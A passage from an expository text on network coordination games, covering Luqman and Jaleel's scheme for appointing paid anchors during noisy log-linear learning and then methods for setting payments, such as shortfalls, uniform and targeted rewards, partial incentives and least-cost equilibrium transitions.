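The methods described so far choose their anchors before play begins and need a complete map of the network, which a firm launching an app rarely has. Luqman and Jaleel's scheme appoints and dismisses anchors during play, using information about one player and that player's neighbours at a time. It relies on players sometimes choosing the worse action, because if nobody were active and nobody ever made a mistake, it would never appoint its first anchor.

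### Players who make mistakes

In Luqman and Jaleel's version of the participation game, an inactive player earns nothing. An active player with $d_i$ neighbours, $m_i$ of them active, earns

$$u_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m_i \geq k, \\ (m_i - k)/d_i & \text{if } m_i < k. \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is positive and does not grow with further active neighbours. A player with too few active neighbours loses an amount proportional to the shortfall divided by their number of neighbours, so a player who is two short loses half as much with 20 neighbours as with ten. The equilibria are the same as in the ordinary participation game.

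Players revise by log-linear learning. At each step one player, drawn at random, reconsiders while everybody else repeats their last choice. The player who reconsiders ends up active with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_i/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, or noise level. (In simulated annealing the temperature belongs to the coordinator's search. Here it describes the players.) *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate* (2024) writes the same rule with a rationality parameter $\beta = 1/T$. When $\beta$ is zero, players toss a coin, and as $\beta$ grows without limit they always play a best response. The idea is an old one in economics: Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied random revision in large populations whose members deal directly with only a few others.

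Luqman and Jaleel mostly use $T = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 1$. The table shows how a player with ten neighbours behaves with these values when $k = 8$.

| Active neighbours | Payoff from being active | Chance of being active after revising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 6.5% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 20.9% |
| 6 | −0.2 | 33.9% |
| 7 | −0.1 | 41.7% |
| 8 or more | 1 | 96.6% |

The noise is large enough that a player one neighbour short of the threshold is active two times in five, whereas a best-responding player never would be. Real adoption is also noisy. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) reviews field studies in which people often adopt after a single neighbour has, and in which each further adopter raises the rate less than fivefold. In the table, going from seven active neighbours to eight raises the rate of activity 2.3-fold.

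### Where noise leads without a coordinator

Noisy players never settle permanently, so theorists look for stochastically stable outcomes, which remain likely as the noise shrinks towards zero. To find them, one adds up the losses that players must accept on the way from one equilibrium to another. A player takes a step that gives them $c$ less than the best response with a probability of roughly $e^{-c/T}$, where $T$ is the noise level. As $T$ falls, the equilibrium that takes small losses to reach and large losses to leave becomes the most likely.

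Luqman and Jaleel work this out for $k=2$ on a few simple networks. In a ring of $n$ players with nobody active, the first to join has no active neighbour and accepts a loss of 1. Each of the next $n-2$ has one active neighbour out of two and accepts a loss of one half, and the last joins at no loss. The losses total $n/2$. Starting from full activity, the first player to leave gives up the bonus $\alpha$, and the rest then leave at no loss. Full activity is therefore stochastically stable only if $\alpha$ exceeds $n/2$, which is 5 for a ring of ten.

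If 19 players form a ring and a twentieth, the hub, is linked to all of them, full activity needs a bonus of only about 0.22, compared with 10 for a plain ring of 20. The hub can join an inactive network at a loss of 2/19, because the payoff divides the shortfall by the number of neighbours. One ring player then joins at a loss of 1/3, and everyone else follows by best response. The hub would not have this advantage if being two neighbours short reduced every player's payoff equally.

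On a five-by-five grid, the same calculation guarantees that inactivity wins when $\alpha$ is below 0.125 and that full activity wins when it is above roughly 0.6. Luqman and Jaleel simulated values in between at $T = 0.1$. Nobody took part at 0.225, activity swung between nobody and everybody at 0.325, and everyone took part from 0.425 upwards. The grid has many partial equilibria, but the runs did not settle at any of them.

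We can't tell from stochastic stability how long the winning outcome takes to arrive. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, point out that the wait can be extremely long in a large population when the noise is extremely small. In the ring of ten, for example, the climb is 5, so at $T=0.1$ the chance of making it in one attempt is about $e^{-50}$, or one in $5 \times 10^{21}$.

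At $T=0.3$ the game moves much faster. Luqman and Jaleel ran log-linear learning without anchors on 100 random networks of 1,000 players, with an average of ten neighbours each. They counted a player as taking part if that player was active in more than 95% of the last 30,000 steps.

| $k$ | Players in the $k$-core | Taking part, from nobody active | Taking part, from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
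| 5 | 973 | 971 | 970 |
| 6 | 919 | 915 | 915 |
| 7 | 820 | 797 | 797 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 279 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to $k=7$, a network that starts inactive climbs to its greatest equilibrium, or very near it, without a coordinator. Best-responding players would have stayed inactive. If people really explore this much, a coordinator's subsidies matter only where no core exists.

The exact figures don't quite fit the stated settings, so they deserve some caution. Under those settings, a player with enough active neighbours still drops out at 3.4% of revisions. With about 30 revisions per player in 30,000 steps, chance alone should leave about a quarter of the satisfied players below the 95% mark, but the reported shortfall at $k=5$ is two players in 973. The 279 players at $k=8$ also can't be an equilibrium, because the 8-core is empty. The simulated rule may have differed in some detail from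 the one described.

### What a player is worth to the neighbours

To decide whom to pay, the coordinator needs a measure of what a player's activity does for others. Luqman and Jaleel start from the sum of everybody's payoffs,

$$\Phi = \sum_j u_j,$$

and take the player's marginal contribution to it. Being active adds the player's own payoff $u_i$, plus whatever it does to the neighbours. That second part is the contribution score,

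$$I_i = \sum_{j \in D_i}\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{d_j}\Big) + \sum_{j \in E_i}\frac{1}{d_j}.$$

$D_i$ contains the active neighbours $j$ who have exactly $k$ active neighbours, counting player $i$. Without $i$, the payoff of each would fall from $\alpha$ to $-1/d_j$. $E_i$ contains the active neighbours $j$ who are below the threshold even when $i$ is active. They are exploring at a loss, which $i$'s activity reduces by $1/d_j$. Active neighbours with more than $k$ active neighbours, counting $i$, would keep the payoff $\alpha$ without $i$, so they add nothing.

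A player qualifies as an anchor if they would not gain from being active unaided but their activity raises the total:

$$u_i \leq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad u_i + I_i > 0.$$

The coordinator then pays them $I_i$ for as long as they hold the status.

Suppose $k=8$ and $\alpha=1$, and a player has ten neighbours, six of them active. Joining would lower this player's payoff by 0.2. Two of the six depend on the player, because each has ten neighbours and reaches eight active ones only if the player joins. The other four have more than enough active neighbours without the player. The score is $2 \times (1 + 0.1) = 2.2$, so the player qualifies, and joining raises the sum of payoffs by 2.0. Without the two dependent neighbours, the score would be zero and the player would get no offer.

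The payment is eleven times the 0.2 that would make the player indifferent. Paying more than 0.2 helps when players' choices are noisy, because an indifferent player joins only half the time, while one who gains 2.0 joins 99.9% of the time. But a payment of 1.2 would make this player as reliable as any satisfied follower, so the rule's payment is nearly twice what that reliability requires.

The score counts only neighbours who are already active, which is a large limitation. Suppose a player has ten inactive neighbours, each of whom has seven active neighbours and needs an eighth before joining. If this player joined, all ten would want to follow. The player's score is still zero, because an inactive neighbour's payoff is zero before and after the player joins, so the coordinator makes no offer. The score also ignores effects beyond immediate neighbours. It measures who would be lost next,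 and the coordinator relies on noise to bring in new players.

In exchange, the coordinator only needs to know how many neighbours the revising player has, which of them are active, and how many active and total neighbours each of those has.

### Hiring, replacing and dismissing

The budget in this scheme is a cap $b$ on the number of anchors at any one time, and not on the money spent. Play starts with no anchors. Each step then goes as follows:

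1. Draw a player at random to revise, and compute $u_i$ and $I_i$ from the current state of the neighbourhood.
2. If the player passes the test and there are fewer than $b$ anchors, make the player an anchor.
3. If all $b$ places are full, look at the anchors who have served a minimum term. If the candidate's score is higher than the lowest score among them, the candidate takes that anchor's place.
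4. Let the player choose by log-linear learning, with the payment included if they are an anchor. An anchor who chooses to be inactive loses the status at once.
5. At regular intervals, release every anchor past the minimum term whose own payoff has become positive, since that player would now stay without being paid.

The minimum term stops the coordinator from swapping anchors faster than anyone can respond. In the simulations, the minimum term was 1,000 steps, with a check for unneeded anchors every 100 steps. One of the 1,000 players revises at each step, so each neighbour of a new anchor gets one chance to react during the term on average, though about 37% get none.

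Without a cap, the coordinator doesn't compare a player with other anchors. It offers anchor status to any player who passes the test and withdraws it when the player next revises, if the player no longer needs it.

An anchor who quits is also less of a problem under the running scheme than under a fixed plan. In the row of ten lit lamps, losing one of the two end anchors darkens most of the row, and under a fixed plan the coordinator does not replace them. Under the running scheme, a neighbour whose departure would now hurt others passes the test at their next revision and gets an offer. Whether the replacement comes in time depends on who revises first.

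### What the proof covers

If the coordinator paid every player their score, satisfied or not, each player's gain from being active would equal the change in $\Phi$. Game theorists call this an exact potential game, with $\Phi$ as its potential, and log-linear learning behaves very well in such games. *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (2023) gives the long-run share of time that play spends at each state $a$, which in terms of the temperature is

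$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\Phi(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\Phi(a')/T}}.$$

As the noise shrinks, the game is nearly always in a state where the sum of payoffs is highest. For $k=8$ and a mean degree of 10, that sum is about 680 with all 1,000 players active and zero with nobody active.

Such a scheme would waste money, however. It would pay 3.3 to a satisfied player with three dependent neighbours, even though that player would have been active without payment. Luqman and Jaleel therefore pay only those who pass the test, so private gains no longer exactly match $\Phi$. Each player's best response is still whichever action gives the higher $\Phi$, which makes this a best-response potential game. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) prove in *The logit-response dynamics* that play in such games converges to the set of Nash equilibria, but need not select the state with the highest potential if the game is not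 an exact potential game.

So the theorem guarantees an equilibrium of the game with payments, but one such equilibrium has nobody active. In it, every score is zero, nobody passes the test, and each player would lose $k/d_i$ by joining alone. The proof therefore does not rule out the outcome the coordinator wanted to escape. It also assumes an unlimited number of anchors. Luqman and Jaleel offer no proof for the rule with a cap, which a coordinator with a budget would use.

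Some payment schemes keep the stronger property. *Airdrop Games* (2025) studies giveaways of digital tokens to people who build up a new platform, where every player receives an equal share of the value handed out. As the noise vanishes, play settles on the outcome that maximises one player's share minus all players' total costs. In one example, two players create value only if both contribute. Both contributing is an equilibrium once each player's share covers their own cost, but noisy play settles there only if the share exceeds twice that cost.

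### Getting started from nobody

When nobody is active, the coordinator can only wait. At $T = 0.3$ and $k=8$, a player with ten neighbours joins an inactive network at 6.5% of revisions, so dozens of players are soon active by mistake. Most of them leave at their next revision, but while they are active the coordinator can act, because the score counts support for players who are exploring.

Suppose everyone has ten neighbours, and a player has $m$ active ones, all below the threshold. If the player joins, they lose $(8-m)/10$ and the neighbours gain $m/10$ in total. The net effect is positive when $m$ is more than four, so the test lowers the number of active neighbours required from eight to five. A player with five receives 0.5, which turns a loss of 0.3 into a gain of 0.2 and raises the chance of joining from 27% to 66%. Players who join then help others to reach five.

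If a tenth of the players are active at random at the start, about four in every 1,000 have five or more active neighbours. In a network of 1,000 players, the coordinator therefore usually has somebody to appoint.

All of this depends on the temperature. At $T=0.1$, the chance of joining an inactive network falls from 6.5% to about one in 3,000. Typically nobody would then be active, and a player would so rarely have five active people around them that the scheme would practically never begin. The grid simulations used that temperature, but with $k=2$, where a couple of mistakes are enough. A coordinator facing cautious players would have to create the early activity itself by paying some seeds that the score would reject.

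### What the simulations found

Luqman and Jaleel tested the scheme on the same kind of random network, starting with nobody active. They counted a player as taking part if it was active in more than 90% of the last 100,000 steps, and they included anchors in the count.

| $k$ | Taking part without anchors | Anchors at the peak | Anchors in the long run | Taking part with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
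| 7 | 797 | about 80 | under 10 | more than without |
| 8 | 0 | about 80 | about 20 | over 700 |
| 9 | 0 | about 60 | about 60 | about 350 |

At $k=8$, the number of anchors rose quickly to about 80, then fell as the growing number of active players made most of them unnecessary. Luqman and Jaleel compare this to an advertising campaign that spends heavily at launch and later concentrates on a few users. In the long run there were about 35 active players per anchor. At $k=9$, the threshold is nearly as high as the average number of neighbours, so the anchors remained necessary. Their number climbed steadily to about 60, with about six active players per anchor.

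At $k=8$, activity rose sharply as the cap on the number of anchors increased from zero to ten, then stayed level. The launch peak of 80 was evidently unnecessary, as were half of the 20 anchors that the uncapped scheme kept. A player passes the test by adding to the current sum of payoffs, even if the crowd would stay active without them. At $k=9$, activity rose until the cap reached about 60.

Beyond those points, extra budget went unused because no other player passed the test. A coordinator who wants everybody active could spend it on anchoring every player with fewer than $k$ neighbours, about 220 at $k=8$, which keeps the whole network active. But the scheme stops earlier, about where $\Phi$ stops rising. About 700 satisfied players already produce a sum of payoffs of about 700, while full activity yields 680, because the poorly connected players lose by taking part. Luqman and Jaleel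 suggest switching to another selection method for the rest of the budget.

They also ran the greedy and annealing methods of Abbas and colleagues on the participation game. With fewer than 180 anchors, neither method activated any players besides the anchors. With more anchors, annealing approached full activity.

The second set of simulations used the resource-sharing game, in which each player holds $s$ of $r$ resources and needs access to all of them. The payoff has the same form as before. A player with access to everything gets $\alpha$, and one who lacks some resources loses in proportion to the number missing. The only change to the score is that a player's value to a neighbour increases with the number of resources the neighbour can get only from that player, and is zero if there are none.

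Without anchors, and at a lower temperature of 0.15, participation under log-linear learning was again close to the size of the core, the set of players who remain active after unravelling from full activity. When players held four of ten resources, 866 took part, against 885 in the core. When they held three of eight, 850 took part, against 870 in the core. When they held three of ten, the core was empty, and only two players took part when everyone started inactive.

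Anchors then raised activity from zero to about 700 in two cases, with about 40 anchors in one and 50 in the other. Players held three of ten resources in one case and two of six in the other. The two-of-six case is odd, because Abbas and colleagues found that 47% of players stayed without help when they held two of six resources in a random network with only eight links per player. Extra links can only make resources easier to find, so an empty core at ten links per player is hard to explain. The network may have been sparser than stated.

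In this game, the older methods, greedy selection and annealing, kept about as many players active as the scheme did with the same number of anchors. The scheme's advantage here is that it needs less information and can replace an anchor who quits.

### Why 20 anchors did more than 180

Noise may explain the gap at $k=8$. Luqman and Jaleel's players make mistakes and those in the greedy and annealing runs do not, so the comparison changes both the selection method and the players' behaviour. No published experiment separates the two, so what follows is inference from the model.

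Noise is entirely responsible for starting activity. If 20 anchors are placed in an inactive network of best-responding players, no followers become active, because a follower would need eight of the anchors as neighbours and the average player has 0.2. The greedy and annealing runs started with everybody active, so their task was easier in that respect, but they still did worse.

If a run of the scheme has come to rest at an equilibrium, every unpaid active player has at least eight active neighbours. With the 20 anchors then fixed and no further mistakes, nobody would want to leave, so the same 20 anchors would keep the same 700 players active without any noise. On that reading, a good set of 20 also exists in the noise-free game, and greedy selection and annealing failed to find it.

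Greedy selection and annealing both fail at $k=8$ because a single anchor in these networks almost never has a follower. Greedy selection therefore faces ties in round after round, and annealing keeps making swaps that don't change the number of followers. Both end up with something close to a random set. For $k=8$ and a mean degree of 10, the equation for randomly placed anchors gives less than one follower for 180 anchors among 1,000 players, which is what the two methods achieved.

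A simple set of anchors chosen by hand does better. In a large random graph with a mean degree of 10, about 75% of the players are in the 7-core, and about 13% of all players have exactly seven neighbours inside it. If those 13% are anchored, everybody else in the 7-core has at least eight active neighbours. In a network of 1,000, that is about 130 anchors holding about 745 players active, with no noise. So at least part of the gap comes from poor search, and 180 overstates what the noise-free game requires. A better search might get well below 130.

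The argument from equilibrium is not conclusive, because play never fully settles at $T = 0.3$. Players who are one neighbour short are active 42% of the time without being paid, and they support others while active. The 20 anchors may also change over time, as the coordinator moves payments to wherever a gap has opened. Either effect would let 20 payments achieve what 20 fixed anchors could not.

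Noise also makes a given crowd harder to keep active than it would be if players never erred. A follower with exactly eight active neighbours, each off 3.4% of the time, finds all eight on only about three quarters of the time. To be active in more than 90% of steps, followers need more active neighbours than the minimum. On balance, noise probably explains how the scheme starts and finds its anchors better than it explains why the scheme needs so few of them afterwards. The resource-sharing runs support this. Those players were also noisy, though at half the temperature, and the noise-free methods still did about as well.

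Even rare mistakes can matter in models of contagion too. Eckles and colleagues study people on a ring, each linked to the four nearest, who always adopt a behaviour once two neighbours have. If nobody adopts with fewer than two, replacing some of the links with random long ones can stop the spread. But if one adopting neighbour is occasionally enough, the random links speed it up. In simulations with 1,000 people, this reversal happened once the chance of adopting below the threshold exceeded 0.74%. Luqman and Jaleel's players make mistakes far more often than that. In the contagion model, however, nobody gives up the new behaviour, so mistakes can only help it spread.

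A simple experiment would settle most of the question. It would hold the 20 anchors from the end of a run fixed, start everyone else active, and let players who never err leave one after another. If about 700 remain, the scheme's advantage is in its search for anchors, and a coordinator could run it on a computer with simulated mistakes to choose them, even where real people make few mistakes. If the network empties, the 20 anchors depend on other people's errors, and more anchors would be needed wherever people are more careful. Luqman and Jaleel do not report this test or any run of the anchor scheme at other temperatures, and nobody else appears to have tested it.

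## How much each chosen player must be paid

The budgets so far have mostly capped the number of paid players. If the budget instead caps total spending, the choice of players depends on how much each one still needs to be paid to join, and that amount falls as others join. The coordinator may therefore choose different players and may want to pay more of them.

### The shortfall

In the participation game, a payment of $p$ raises the gain from being active to $m_i + p - k$ for a player with $m_i$ active neighbours, so the smallest payment that makes the player join is

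$$p_i = \max(0,\; k - m_i).$$

This is the shortfall between the player's threshold and the support they already have. Each neighbour who joins lowers it by one.

The required payment falls faster as neighbours switch in games where players also lose something by differing from their neighbours. In Ye and colleagues' coordination game with no advantage for the new behaviour, a player with two neighbours on the new behaviour and three on the old earns 2 by switching and 3 by staying, so the payment must cover a shortfall of 1. If one of those three neighbours switches, the player earns 3 by switching and 2 by staying, and needs no payment.

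Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, give the general formula for two-action coordination games. A player with $d_i$ neighbours needs a reward per neighbour of

$$r_i = \gamma_i - \frac{\delta_i m_i}{d_i},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is what the player loses by being active next to an inactive neighbour, and $\delta_i$ is how much the comparison improves when that neighbour switches. In the example $\gamma_i = 1$ and $\delta_i = 2$, so the reward is 0.2 for each of five neighbours, or 1 in all.

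Suppose the coordinator switches players on one at a time and pays each their shortfall once, when they join. Each link lowers the payment only to whichever of its two players joins later, and by at most one unit. Switching on all $n$ players in a network with $L$ links therefore costs at least $nk - L$. The cost is exactly $nk - L$ if no player has more active neighbours than they need when they join.

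For the dark row of ten readers, with $k=2$ and nine links, the total payment is $20 - 9 = 11$. No reader has more than two neighbours, so each link reduces the total by 1, whatever the order. Switching on seeds 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 in that order costs 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Going along the row from reader 1 costs 2 for the first reader and 1 for each of the other nine. The first plan pays six readers and the second pays all ten, but a coordinator who cares only about total spending has no reason to prefer either.

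### Twenty players at two prices

In the earlier group of 100, 10 players always join, 50 join once 30% of the others are active, and 40 join once 60% are. Paying 20 of the 50 or 20 of the 40 brings in everybody, but the two plans cost different amounts. Since the thresholds are shares, payments can use the same unit, so a payment of 0.1 makes up for a missing tenth of the others.

The first player from the 60% group sees 10 of 99 others active and needs $0.6 - 10/99$, or about 0.50. The twentieth sees 29 and needs 0.31. The total is

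$$20 \times 0.6 - \frac{10 + 11 + \dots + 29}{99} \approx 8.1.$$

Payments to players from the 30% group start at 0.20 and fall to 0.007, for a total of about 2.1. No plan that pays each player once, on joining, costs less, because activity has to rise from 10 to 30 and everyone who could join along the way has a threshold of at least 30%.

The best number of players to pay can also differ between the two budgets. In the variant with 45 players waiting for 30% and 45 waiting for 60%, the smallest sufficient set is 20 players from the 60% group, who again cost 8.1. The coordinator could instead pay 20 players from the 30% group, wait for the other 25 to follow, and then pay five from the 60% group, who by then need only small payments. This plan pays 25 players but costs 2.2.

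These low totals depend on the coordinator waiting for each player to join before paying the next. If the coordinator pays 20 players from the 30% group all at once, each sees only the original ten active, and the total rises from 2.1 to 4.0. *Time-Bounded Influence Diffusion with Incentives* (2018) limits the number of rounds and gives a fast method for finding the cheapest payments in a group where everyone is linked to everyone.

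The strictest deadline leaves no time for a cascade. *Attaining Equilibria Using Control Sets* (Polevoy and Schweichhart, 2023) defines a direct control set as a group of players who, by playing their part in the desired equilibrium, make it a best response for everyone else to play theirs. In the original group, the smallest such set consists of all 40 players with a 60% threshold, twice the number needed if the coordinator can wait for a cascade.

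### One reward for everybody

A coordinator sometimes has to offer everyone the same reward. In *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks*, Riehl, Ramazi and Cao work out the smallest reward that suffices when players best-respond. They first prove that when the payoff to an action in a coordination game rises, players switch only towards that action, and that the equilibrium they reach is unique. The coordinator can therefore test any reward in a single run, with players updating in any order.

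Two further observations turn this into a search. At the smallest sufficient reward, some player is just indifferent at some number of active neighbours, so only finitely many values need testing. And if one reward brings in everybody, so does any larger one. The method is:

1. List every reward that would make some player indifferent at some possible number of active neighbours.
2. Sort the list and test the value in the middle.
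3. If everyone ends up active, discard the larger values. Otherwise discard the tested value and the smaller ones.
4. Repeat until one value remains.

In the group of 100, there are 71 candidate rewards (20 from players with the lower threshold, 50 from those with the higher one, and zero), so seven runs are enough. Each chosen player must be paid $0.3 - 10/99$, or about 0.20. At that reward, all 50 players with the lower threshold join, and the remaining 40 then join without needing it.

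A uniform reward is simple but expensive, because it also goes to people who would have joined for less or for nothing. The table compares the total costs.

| Plan for the group of 100 | Players paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the 30% threshold, one after another | 20 | 2.1 |
| 20 with the 30% threshold, all at once | 20 | 4.0 |
| 20 with the 60% threshold, one after another | 20 | 8.1 |
| The same reward for everyone who is active | 100 | 19.9 |

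### Rewards aimed at individuals

If the coordinator can set a different reward for each player, the amounts follow from the shortfalls and the remaining question is the order. Riehl and his co-authors' method, Iterative Potential-to-Reward Optimization (IPRO), works like this:

1. For each inactive player, compute the reward that would make them switch now.
2. Simulate the cascade that would follow, and measure how much the network's potential would rise.
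3. Reward the player with the largest rise per unit of reward.
4. Let everyone respond, and go back to step 1 until everybody is active.

The potential is a single number that measures progress towards full activity. In Sakhaei and colleagues' version for best-responders, each player contributes their number of active neighbours minus the number they need, plus one if they are inactive. When a player with $d$ neighbours becomes active, each neighbour's term rises by one and the player's own falls by one, so the total rises by $d-1$. The rule therefore gives more weight to well-connected players, who then support many others.

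In the group of 100, all players have the same number of links, so the rule picks the cheapest player who is not yet active. This leads to paying 20 players from the 30% group, which is the plan that costs 2.1.

The problem as stated in these papers minimises the sum of the reward rates, not the total payment. The reward is added to the payoff from each neighbour, so a player with 20 neighbours collects it 20 times. A coordinator with a limited budget should therefore multiply each rate by the player's number of neighbours before comparing candidates. Otherwise, well-connected players will look cheaper than they are.

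Players who imitate need a different kind of payment. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, study players who copy whichever neighbour earns the most. Paying an inactive imitator to switch makes no sense here, so the coordinator pays an already active player enough to earn more than every inactive player the target might copy. If nobody is active, no reward can start the network, because there is no active player to copy.

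They compared IPRO with simpler rules for choosing whom to reward. In each network, they scattered players at random in a square and linked those close to each other. The figures are the mean incentives needed for full activity.

| Rule for choosing whom to reward | Networks of various sizes | 20 players, varying density | 20 players, varying payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
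| Largest rise in potential | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.131 |
| Highest earner | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.121 |
| Smallest reward needed | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| Most links | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| Potential per unit of reward (IPRO) | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Exhaustive search | – | 0.063 | 0.116 |

IPRO came within 2% of the optimal cost, while random choice cost 37% more than the optimum in one test and 23% more in the other. But paying the player with the most links came within 5% and tied with IPRO in the tests on size, so most of the gain came from avoiding a bad choice. Ignoring the price, as the second rule does, cost more than ignoring the spread. The comparison with the optimum covers only 20 players.

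Targeted rewards cost much less than a uniform reward, but for imitators the saving shrank as networks grew. Riehl and colleagues had found that for best-responders the saving increased with network size.

A real population probably mixes the two types, and nobody has found a potential for such mixtures. Sakhaei and colleagues avoid this problem with INRO (iterative number to reward optimization), which uses the number of players who switch instead of the rise in potential. It works for any population of coordinating players, who switch to an action only if somebody else has switched to it. They prove that best-responders, imitators, and imitators who copy only when doing so raises their own payoff are all coordinating if everybody in the network earns most by matching their neighbours. Such a network settles down with probability one if players revise their actions in random order.

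They tested INRO on 100 networks at each setting, with 20 to 140 players, or 5 to 15 when they also computed the true optimum. INRO came close to the optimum and did about as well as IPRO in the populations for which IPRO exists. Their runs of IPRO divided each player's gain by the reward raised to the fourth power, so a player who costs twice as much has to bring sixteen times the gain. IPRO therefore picks the cheapest player almost every time, which may be why it made little difference whether they measured the gain by potential or headcount.

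The budgeted version is the same except that it considers only players whose reward fits within the remaining budget, and stops when there are none. Activity jumps here too, as it did with a cap on the number of paid players. With a budget of 2.0 in the group of 100, the coordinator can afford 16 players, no one else joins, and activity stops at 26. With a budget of 2.1, it reaches all 100.

### Partial incentives

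Many methods for choosing seeds pay a player's full threshold or nothing, which rules out partial payments that lower a threshold without removing it. Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues (2015), in *Optimizing Spread of Influence in Weighted Social Networks via Partial Incentives*, show how much this can cost. Suppose 100 players all observe one another, and 98 of them need one active neighbour while the other two need all 99. If the coordinator can only pay full thresholds, it must pay one of the two demanding players 99 to activate everyone. With partial payments, it pays 1 to an easy player, and the other 97 easy players follow. Each demanding player is then one neighbour short, so a second payment of 1 activates one of them and the other follows, for a total of 2.

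Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2014), in *How to Influence People with Partial Incentives*, give an example where partial payments activate $n$ times as many players as full payments. The $n$ players stand in a line, and each is influenced only by the one before, whose activity meets half of their threshold for becoming active. Paying one player in full uses the whole budget, whereas splitting it activates everyone. Much of that gap arises because the paper's standard model charges a full unit for any player, although each threshold here is only $2/(n+1)$. If the coordinator could buy players at their thresholds, the same budget would activate about half the line, so partial payment accounts for a factor of about two.

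Partial payments also help when thresholds are unknown. In another of their examples, 100 players with random thresholds form a one-way cycle. With a budget of 5, spreading the money evenly activates about 99 players on average, while buying five evenly spaced players activates about 64. Demaine and colleagues prove that greedy selection keeps its guarantee of nearly 63% with partial payments and random thresholds. It still has no such guarantee when thresholds are known, so *A Polyhedral Approach to Least Cost Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (2022) uses integer programming instead.

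For known thresholds, Cordasco and colleagues build the payments backwards, starting with the player who should join last:

1. If some player needs more neighbours than remain in the network, raise that player's payment by the difference.
2. Otherwise, remove the player with the highest value of $\frac{t(t+1)}{d(d+1)}$, where $t$ is the number of neighbours the player still needs and $d$ the number remaining. This player will join after all of those neighbours, without further payment.
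3. Repeat until nobody is left.

The method finds the cheapest payments on trees and on networks where everybody is linked to everybody. On other networks, when no threshold exceeds the player's number of neighbours, its total is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{t_i(t_i+1)}{2(d_i+1)},$$

with $t_i$ and $d_i$ now the original threshold and number of neighbours. Suppose everyone has ten neighbours and needs eight. The bound is then 3.27 per player, while the link count from before shows that no plan can cost less than $8 - 5 = 3$. The method is therefore within about 9% of the cheapest plan on every such network.

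No comparable guarantee holds for all networks. Cao (2023), in *Control of networked coordination games*, describes exact targeting as computationally complex. Cordasco and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of about $2^{(\log n)^{1-\epsilon}}$ of the lowest total payment, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial. The 3-SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 are far slower than that, so this result stands.

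On 18 real networks, with each threshold drawn at random between 1 and the number of neighbours, partial payments always cost less than full ones. These are four of them:

| Network | Players | Cost with partial payments | Cost with full payments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 4,941 | 767 | 974 |
| Amazon | 262,111 | 52,703 | 85,410 |
| Facebook sample | 4,039 | 1,658 | 5,531 |
| BlogCatalog3 | 10,312 | 161 | 3,925 |

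The median saving across all 18 was a little over half. Both columns come from heuristics, so the ratios may differ from those between the true minimums.

Paying shortfalls doesn't help much if the coordinator approaches players in a bad order. Cordasco and colleagues also tried a rule that starts with the best-connected players and pays each one the threshold minus the number of neighbours already chosen. On the Facebook sample, this rule cost 29,605, about 18 times as much as their method. Well-connected players tend to have high thresholds when thresholds are drawn this way, and the rule pays them before their neighbours could join.

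### Moving between equilibria at least cost

All these totals include only one payment per player. If the coordinator has to pay in every round until the change sustains itself, the total also depends on the path between the two equilibria. Durand and colleagues study how many players to force, while Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition*, study how much money the transition takes, with the shift from petrol to electric cars as their example.

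In their game, one player faces $k$ identical others, and players may have more than two strategies. In each round, every player responds to what the others did in the previous round. A mediator who wants a player to use a different strategy pays the difference between the player's best payoff and the payoff from the requested strategy. The cost of a path is the sum of these payments over all rounds.

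Calculating the payments is a shortest-path problem. Each combination of strategies is a point on a map, and the payment needed to go from one point to another is the distance between them. The map can be very large. If the single player and each of ten others have two strategies, there are 2,048 points. But the ten are interchangeable, so only the number choosing each strategy matters, which leaves 22 points. The problem is therefore tractable when there are few players, or when the identical players have few strategies, however many players there are.

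With many players and many strategies, even deciding whether the move can be free is NP-complete. A free path exists when players can switch between strategies that pay them equally until one particular player's best response changes. In the proof, each of the other players moves at no cost to a strategy that represents a set of three items. The remaining player then moves to the target for free only if no item is in two of the chosen sets, and finding such sets is known to be hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a cost within any fixed multiple of the minimum, because when the minimum is zero, every multiple of it is also zero.

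The earlier advice to recruit slowly holds if players stay active after a single payment, but recruiting quickly is cheaper if the coordinator has to keep paying them until enough others join. Suppose the coordinator of the 100 players adds one player from the 30% group per round and pays every recruit whatever they still need to stay active. The payments total about 17.0 before the rest of the group follows. Recruiting all 20 in the first round costs 4.0 in that round and 0.1 in the next, and nobody needs a payment from the third round on.

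### When payments can stop

A coordinator can stop paying any group of players all at once when each of them has at least as many active neighbours as their threshold. Nobody in the group wants to leave while the others stay, so the state is an equilibrium without those payments. Players who still have fewer active neighbours than their threshold must be paid the remaining shortfall for as long as the activity is to last.

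In the row of ten readers, only readers 1 and 10 still need a payment once every lamp is on, and each needs one unit. Starting the row costs 11 units once, and keeping it lit costs 2 units in every period. The coordinator must not stop paying the other four seeds too early. If reader 3's payments end before readers 2 and 4 have turned on their lamps, reader 3 has no lit neighbour and switches off, and readers 2 and 4 never start.

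In the group of 100, once all 20 paid players have joined, each of them sees 29 of the 99 others active, just under 30%. If payments ended then, some of the 20 could drop out and activity might fall back. Once one unpaid player has also joined, each of the 20 sees 30 of the 99 others active and wants to stay, so the coordinator could stop paying with 69 players still to join.

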